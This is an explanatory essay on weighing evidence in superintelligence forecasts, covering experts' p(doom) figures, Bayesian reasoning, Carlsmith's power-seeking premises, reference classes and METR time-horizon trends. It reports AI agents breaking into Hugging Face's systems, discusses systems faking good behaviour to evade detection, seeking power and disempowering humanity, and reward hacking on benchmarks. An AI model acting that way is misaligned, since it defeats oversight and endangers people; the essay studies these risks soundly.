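# How to weigh technical evidence, expert judgement and market prices in forecasts of superintelligence

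## The range of forecasts and the kinds of evidence behind them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It is still theoretical, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will build it soon. At the extremes of the forecasts, some people fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, while others expect abundance, meaning a lasting and very large rise in output and living standards. Much of the dispute is about alignment, that is, whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. People who follow the subject often summarize their view as a p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is their personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

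In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI, wrote that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Economists cover such cases with a broader term than superintelligence. They use "transformative AI" for AI that changes living standards or human survival on a large and lasting scale.

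### What prominent people have said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him the next day. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the figure is Hubinger's own, not his employer's, and that he later said the risk from today's models remains low; his forecast is about systems that do not exist yet.

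The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, about Hubinger's number. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. His own range is 10–20%, which he described as more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

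Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, gave the opposite answer that month. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and called predictions of extinction "not grounded in science". On a podcast in October, he said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before.

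The best-known hopeful voice is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who speaks of a future of "radical abundance", as The Japan Times paraphrases him. The phrase comes without a probability or date, so it is harder to test than Hubinger's 10%. People who use it may also worry about AI's risks. Altman himself backed calls in September 2026 to slow the pace of frontier development. Hinton used the same phrase in a November interview, which Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* summarises. He said he does not consider himself a doomer and thinks AI could lead to a wonderful future if people manage its risks. The failure he described there was a torn society with mass unemployment and a huge gulf between rich and poor, a very bad outcome in which everyone may still be alive.

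Others expect neither extreme any time soon. The researchers Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun doubt that today's neural networks show that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent, according to a brief mention in Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. Someone who agrees with them can give a low p(doom) for the next decade without taking a view on whether superintelligence would be safe.

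Published estimates range from 0.38% for human extinction by the end of this century to 30.5% for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, a factor of about eighty. The figures come from two studies cited by The Irish Times, which took both from *Prophecy*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. She concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

The forecasts vary partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. Huang's 0% covers the period to 2030, and Hubinger's 10% covers the period to about 2036. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.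 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which includes these last two statements, calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. One person could give a figure near zero for 2030, 10% for 2036 and 25% for some very bad outcome without contradicting herself.

Forecasts also change when they are reported. The Irish Times changed Hubinger's time frame from a decade to "by 2030", which is a far stronger claim. Hinton's 10–20% refers to extinction in some reports and to "catastrophic harm" in others. Forecasters would disagree less if they all addressed the same outcome and date, but some disagreement would remain because Huang rejects the whole line of reasoning that leads Hinton to a figure above 1%.

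### Three kinds of evidence

A forecaster who wants more than other people's numbers can draw on technical evidence, expert judgement and market prices.

Technical evidence consists of measurements of what AI systems can do, tests of how they behave, and arguments about how more capable systems would behave. It is appealing because it concerns the systems themselves, and because another laboratory can repeat a measurement and find a mistake.

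Expert judgement is what informed people conclude from everything they know. Experts can weigh facts that no benchmark measures, and a forecaster who answers many questions builds a track record that shows how far to trust her.

Market prices reflect what investors will pay for shares, bonds and other assets whose value depends on the future. The case for them, according to The Japan Times, is that markets pool the views of many sophisticated investors who lose money when they are wrong.

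The same evidence can support different forecasts. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) describes a technical community split over the episode. Some saw a preview of worse to come, and others accused the critics of reading human traits into software that was following instructions. Nvidia's market value of $5.3 trillion in September 2026 shows that investors expect large profits from AI chips, but such profits over the next few years are compatible with abundance, an ordinary boom or a later catastrophe.

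### The concepts needed to weigh them

Suppose a couple want to know whether their old boiler will fail this winter, and they learn that ten of a hundred boilers of the same make and age failed last winter. Those hundred boilers are a **reference class**, a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome serves as a starting estimate of its probability in a new case. The couple's 10% estimate is their **prior**, the probability they hold before they consider a given piece of evidence.

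Then the boiler starts to knock. A plumber tells them that 60% of boilers that are about to fail make this noise, and so do 15% of sound ones. The noise is therefore four times as likely from a failing boiler as from a sound one, which gives a **likelihood ratio** of four. To apply it, the couple convert their prior into odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If failing and sound boilers knocked equally often, the ratio would be one and the noise should not change the couple's estimate.

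The plumber's own estimate is that the boiler has a 30% chance of failing. Whether to take that estimate seriously depends on her **calibration**, the match between the probabilities she states and how often such events happen. If she is well calibrated, roughly three in ten of the boilers she gave a 30% chance of failing will have failed. Checking this takes a long record of her estimates, because the outcome for one boiler isn't enough.

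If a couple can borrow £3,000 for a new boiler at 5% a year and they expect prices to rise by 3%, their **real interest rate**, the rate after subtracting expected inflation, is about 2%. This is what the loan costs them in goods rather than pounds. The rate matters for AI forecasts because people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save.

Suppose instead that the couple sell the house, and every buyer brings a surveyor who hears the knocking. Buyers will offer about £920 less, which is 31% of the £3,000 replacement. A later buyer who hears the knocking and thinks he has found a reason to pay less will find that the price is already lower. The **efficient market hypothesis** is the same claim about financial markets, that prices already reflect the information available to investors.

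Finally, suppose the couple replace the boiler with a prototype that works on a new principle and has never run through a winter. One engineer compares it with boilers and another with experimental engines, which fail much more often, and they cannot agree on what would make it break. This is **deep uncertainty**, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them.

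The two machines also illustrate a distinction that Frank Knight drew in 1921. The old boiler presents a *risk* because the couple know the odds, at least roughly, while the prototype presents *uncertainty* because they don't. Everyday speech and most of the debate about AI use "risk" for both. A p(doom) of 10% is expressed in the same way as known odds, but there is very little evidence behind it.

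This helps explain why the September statements caused such alarm. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear something like an aircraft maker's head of safety saying the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hinton has said he means his figures in something like the first way. According to Infobae, he told the Guardian in October that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious. He gave the example of a bus, which you wouldn't board if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

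The comparison is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because buses have crash records and superintelligence has none. But his practical point does not need exact odds. His objection to 1% is also reasonable, because a forecast of 1% implies 99% confidence that things will not go that way, and a person who admits that nobody can estimate the risk cannot justify that confidence. The same reasoning counts against Huang's zero. But it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 3% or 30%, and a forecaster needs evidence to choose among them.

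### Why this forecast is unusual

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert forecasters are often too vague to be held to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, points out that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans, which would leave nobody to check it.

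Human survival would also be weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they give survival 90% and 99.9%. Survival to 2036 would therefore favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. An observer who initially trusted them equally should then favour the second by about 53 to 47.

Forecasting smaller disasters partly gets round the problem. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check whether the smaller losses happen and score those forecasts. How much they can learn about extinction from the scores depends on whether small and total disasters have the same causes, which is disputed.

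Forecasters of superintelligence also have no past case to learn from. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton told the BBC. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes the complaint from the sceptical side: nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. A weather forecaster, by contrast, has thousands of earlier days to learn from. Even the choice of what to measure is open in forecasts of superintelligence. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but never seriously asked what form it would take. Even if their totals were perfectly accurate, they would not have helped the company foresee laptops and game consoles.

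Many of the forecasters also have a stake in the answer. AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown, and Hinton has made this point about Huang. Huang argued in his CBS News interview that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of its products. Hubinger posted his estimate when Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Some readers took the post for fear marketing, while others thought it was a terrible blunder. Some motives are not financial. Véliz mentions wishful thinking and appetite for risk, and adds that executives with fortunes and bunkers may believe they are safer than they are.

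The likelihood ratio gives a way to handle this without guessing at anyone's motives. If a chip-maker's chief executive would call the danger zero whether or not it was real, his saying so has a ratio close to one and should barely change a listener's estimate. Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Their choices are good evidence that they believe what they say, but not evidence of how well calibrated either man is.

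## Defining the outcome and choosing a starting estimate

A forecaster has to define the outcome before she weighs evidence about it, because the definition can more than double the estimate. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to do so. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as an AI loyal to a regime with abhorrent values. This second danger applies to the remaining 80%, so it adds 24 percentage points. His p(doom) is therefore 20%, the figure he publishes, if doom means AIs that want to eliminate humanity, and 44% if it means any permanent loss of humanity's potential.

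### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

Extinction is the narrowest of the outcomes that people call doom, because the cause has to reach practically everyone. Some forecasts instead concern the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, which would leave more people alive than in 2010. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose control of their future and never regain it, could happen without anyone dying.

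A forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity has made a mistake, because extinction includes those deaths. Mass death and disempowerment, however, can each happen without the other. A pandemic designed with an AI's help could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge. Machines could also come to make every important decision, with no way for people to regain power, while people remained well fed.

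Whether human disempowerment is a catastrophe depends partly on values. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a loose definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an existential catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilization could realistically have. By that definition, losing control to AIs is catastrophic only if they go on to build something much worse than humans would have built. Carlsmith is 95% confident that unintended, permanent disempowerment would qualify. Someone who expects AIs to be happy, or to work out what is right and act on it, could accept all his technical claims and still give a much lower probability, and experiments on AI systems won't settle that disagreement.

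### Deadlines and conditions

Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% has a deadline of about 2036. If the annual risk were constant, 10% by 2036 would mean 4% by 2030, 22% by 2050 and 54% by 2100. Two people who agree on the annual risk could therefore give figures that differ by a factor of thirteen if one forecasts to 2030 and the other to 2100.

The danger is unlikely to be constant over time, though. If it comes from superintelligence, it is small before superintelligence arrives, and may be small afterwards if humans get through the transition in control. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on how soon the technology arrives, while a forecast for 2100 depends mostly on how it turns out. Alexander, for example, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that the point of no return follows within three years. Multiplying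 those by his 20%, which has no deadline, puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by about 2030 at roughly 1%.

A forecast can also be conditional, meaning it assumes some other event has happened. "If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 50% chance that it kills everyone" is a conditional forecast. A person who believes this and gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century has an unconditional forecast of 5%. Someone else may give superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving and only a 6% chance of killing everyone if it does, which also comes to about 5%. If they compare only their unconditional forecasts, they will think they agree, and they will be puzzled when a new record on a capability test alarms the first person but barely changes the second person's forecast.

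Government action matters in the same way. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want humanity gone if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives pushed them. His 20% reflects the effort that companies actually make. He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time. If a pause removed the danger completely, this would cut his 20% to 12%. He leaves it at 20% because he thinks a pause mostly postpones the danger and is more likely in worlds that were already safer, where progress is slow and smaller accidents have frightened people.

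Many forecasters never say which policies they are assuming, which can make a low estimate misleading. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 3% because she expects strict regulation. If a minister reads the 3% and decides that regulation is unnecessary, the estimate no longer applies. Anyone using a forecast to choose a policy needs at least two estimates, one with the policy and one without.

### What would count as abundance

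Abundance also needs a definition, which could be based on a rate of economic growth. An economy growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing by 30% doubles in under three. But a single year of 30% growth could be a recovery from a disaster, so the definition has to include how long the growth lasts. Ten years of 30% growth would make output about fourteen times as large.

Another option is to define the outcome as a level of income, but it is easy to choose one that's too low. At 2% annual growth, average income in 2100 will be more than four times its 2026 level even without superintelligence, so a forecast that people will be four times richer by then implies almost nothing about AI.

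Neither measure shows how the money is distributed. If output rises tenfold and the richest 1% receive all of the increase, average income rises tenfold but the typical person gains nothing. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI creates an underclass lasting longer than a generation. He gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like a utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it would also look like one to people today. The difference between these two estimates comes from futures in which entertainment and drugs keep people very happy while they lose something important about being human.

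The probabilities of abundance and doom don't have to add up to 100%, because both or neither could happen. Output could grow enormously under machines that humans no longer control, which would count as abundance on the growth measure and as an existential catastrophe on Carlsmith's. Superintelligence may also never arrive, or may arrive and leave the world recognisably as it was.

### Splitting the question into steps

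A forecaster who finds "will AI cause extinction by 2100?" too big to answer can break it into smaller questions. Suppose that she gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by then. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it escapes human control or that people misuse it on a large scale. If that happens, she puts 30% on extinction. She multiplies the three:

60% × 40% × 30% = 7.2%

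There is a 24% chance that superintelligence arrives and people lose control of it or misuse it. Of that, 7.2 points are extinction and 16.8 are lesser harm, some of it permanent. There is a 36% chance that superintelligence arrives and stays in responsible hands, and if half of those cases bring abundance, the chance of abundance is 18%. In the remaining 40%, there is no superintelligence. The same woman can truthfully say that her probability of extinction is 7%, that it is 12% if superintelligence arrives, and that her probability of serious trouble is 24%.

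The 7.2% is sensitive to errors in its three inputs. If she raises each by a third, to 80%, 53% and 40%, the result is 17%. If she lowers each by a third, to 40%, 27% and 20%, it is 2%, about an eighth as much. With six steps, the same errors would produce a 64-fold difference. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell 40% from 53% on a question like whether people will lose control of a machine that doesn't exist yet. The range is this wide only when all the errors go in the same direction, but they often will, since a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next.

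### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known serious attempt to do this. It covers catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power over people because their objectives are not what their makers intended. It excludes people who use AI to seize power, as well as misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

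| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
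| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His reasons matter more than the figures. He gives the third premise only 40% because he thinks developers may be able to train out most visible power-seeking, and because a system that fakes good behaviour needs particular incentives and has to avoid detection by people looking for it. He gives the fourth 65% because many developers will be competing and he expects the less careful ones to go ahead anyway. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and that people would have strong reasons to respond. So his estimate already assumes a fair amount of regulation and recall. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises exactly.

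Dropping the first premise makes the forecast conditional on such systems being possible and affordable by 2070. The probabilities of the remaining five premises then multiply to about 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect the technology sooner or had become more pessimistic about controlling it. He had already warned readers not to rely on the number. His low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

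His third, fourth and fifth premises all draw on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, a reader whom Thorstad persuades to cut the third from 40% to 4%, leaving the others unchanged, would arrive at a final estimate of 0.5%.

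### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Critics have also argued that the method gives too low a probability. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum page for Carlsmith's draft, objected that Carlsmith's 5% made him far too confident that no such disaster will happen, much as Hinton objects to 1%.

There is good reason to suspect that long chains of premises push estimates down. People are reluctant to say 99%, so they say 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to 35% even if each step is almost certain. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, developers have failed at alignment and governments have failed to prevent the damage, and both failures should raise the estimated chance that the next safeguard fails too. A forecaster who pictures today's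 world at every step will miss this. Carlsmith lists both problems, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith adds that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of the kind of disaster he describes.

But as Carlsmith replies, a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. That is a weak test, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be whether people who had never seen the long version arrived at similar figures from the short one.

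The bias can also run the other way. Suppose that survival requires researchers to solve alignment, every leading developer to use the solution, and nobody to misuse the result. At 80% each, the chance of survival is 51% and the chance of doom is 49%. This is much higher than Carlsmith's result because this chain treats any single failure as fatal, whereas his requires a series of failures. Which chain is more realistic depends on whether people will get a chance to correct their mistakes, and a forecaster should form a view on that before choosing one. It also helps to write down a direct guess at the overall probability first. If the guess is far from the product, at least one of the inputs needs another look.

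### Starting from past cases

The other way to get a first number is to take a prior from a reference class, as the couple with the old boiler did, and only then adjust for what is special about AI. Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually work in this order. Critics argue that no past case is similar enough to superintelligence to give a meaningful prior. Forecasters who do use reference classes have to choose among several.

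In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected the reference classes he could find for "superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence), roughly what others call superintelligence. Depending on how he combined them, his priors for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His fifty-year frequencies mostly describe what happens once such AI exists, so a forecaster who doubts that it will arrive by 2070 should multiply them by her own probability that it will.

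The low end comes from other seriously proposed threats to human survival, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The chance that any one of them causes extinction over fifty years averages about 0.005%, and the highest is 0.056%. One reason to start here is that much of the case for AI extinction rests on argument rather than observation, and many alarming arguments about other threats have turned out to describe tiny risks. Another is that killing every human is hard, whatever the cause. The main objection is that a system that pursues goals, unlike an asteroid, could notice survivors and adapt to them.

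The high end comes from the arrival of humans. Between half and two-thirds of the world's megafauna, the large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out after people reached them, depending on whether one counts species or the broader groups called genera. Losses were much heavier in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside them. But humans are one of several kinds of intelligent ape, and the others didn't wipe out other species. Dividing two-thirds by the four living genera of great apes gives about 17%. Dividing by the 72 genera of primates gives less than 1%.

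Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight, reasoning that most arguments about superintelligence are about intelligence in general and so should also apply to clever animals. Carlsmith is more sceptical of the comparison. He notes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

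Earlier inventions fall in between. Freitas-Groff counted technologies that might reasonably have frightened people when they were new, none of which caused extinction. A record of zero disasters doesn't prove zero risk, so he used a standard formula that starts at a 50% risk and moves toward zero as safe cases accumulate. After *n* harmless inventions, the risk for the next one is 1/(2 + 2*n*), so after ten it is 1/22, or 4.5%. Most of that figure comes from the starting assumption. The record rules out very little, because even if each of ten inventions had carried a 37% risk of extinction, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all.

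With so many reference classes available, two people can keep countering each other's choice with a different one, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from. He replies that the exercise at least shows what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate, and that only one class, the unadjusted fate of the megafauna, puts extinction well above 50% on its own.

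People who agree on the classes can still disagree about how to average them. The ordinary weighted mean of his fifty-year extinction figures is almost 4%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies values and takes a root, is 0.03%. A tiny value barely affects the ordinary mean but pulls the geometric mean down sharply. For example, the ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%, halfway between them in orders of magnitude. The ordinary mean suits someone who thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, and the geometric mean suits someone who sees them all as noisy estimates of the same quantity.

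The prior also depends on which outcome is being forecast. When Freitas-Groff asked what share of humanity's present resources such an AI would come to control, his priors ranged from 5% to 60%. Humans, governments and companies have all taken over large shares of the resources around them, usually without exterminating other groups. He places existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between his two ranges.

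A few percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the probability of extinction within fifty years of superintelligence's arrival, provided the forecaster also carries a much lower and a much higher figure through the rest of her work. Someone who finds Thorstad convincing has reason to lean toward the lower figure, based on asteroids, and someone who expects AI systems to compete with people for resources will lean toward the higher one, based on mammoths. The second person has already used the argument about power-seeking to choose her prior, so she shouldn't count it again as fresh evidence.

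## Capability trends as evidence of when superintelligence could arrive

To turn that starting estimate into a forecast with a deadline, a forecaster also needs the chance that superintelligence arrives by then. People often estimate this chance by extending a trend. They choose a measure of what AI systems can do, fit a growth rate to the scores of past systems, choose a score that would matter, and calculate when the trend would reach it. Data can guide the choice of measure and growth rate, but the choice of score is mostly judgement, because nobody knows what score on any test would mean that superintelligence is close.

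The most popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes a very rapid rise to superintelligence, considers the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolation, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

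### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for writing and running code, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

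chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* grows. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

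METR (2026) published these estimates in January, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
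| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that March, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

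### From a doubling time to a date

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The January 2026 revision gives a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, as the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set.

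Suppose a forecaster decides that the level that matters is a task that would take a person a working month, about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings away. Counting from March 2026, she gets these dates:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
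| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The growth rate matters more the further she extrapolates. The fastest and slowest rates give dates 14 months apart for the month-long task and almost two and a half years apart for the year-long one. An error in the starting point, by contrast, moves all of a row's dates by the same amount. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, each date comes one doubling time earlier.

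*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, tested for errors in both the doubling times and the horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, whereas METR treats those times as known exactly. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months.

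Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth since then was relatively easy. One rough check is to use only models with horizons above 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the fast growth doesn't seem to come only from tasks in the easier range.

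A second measure gives a similar rate. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at 125.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, and puts growth on the index since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Among the models that METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the conversion comes from METR's own results and both measures rely on tests that a computer can mark.

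Another measure would have given a forecaster a different picture. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply. The time horizon grew about sixtyfold over much of that flat period, because the gains came from later stages of training, which this measure doesn't capture.

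### What the horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low bar, and time horizons are much shorter at higher rates. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours. Starting from 4 hours instead of 16 adds two doublings, which at the four-month rate moves the forecast date for month-long tasks from spring 2027 to the end of that year. Even 80% would be too low for work that nobody checks, since a project that depends on three such tasks would succeed only about half the time. METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

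The task set also has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models are now in that range, where forecasters most need data.

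Cheating can distort the scores. A model may satisfy the program that marks a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs by machine and by hand, and human reviewers rescore them. Any cheating they miss makes the estimated time horizon too long, but marking a run as a failure makes it too short if the model could have done the task honestly.

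The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge that nobody has written down. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so METR compares them to new hires. An employee who knows the code could often finish much sooner. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program marks it.

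OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), based on the company's own research, estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the benchmark trend is misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for faulty tasks and tools. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations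 predict.

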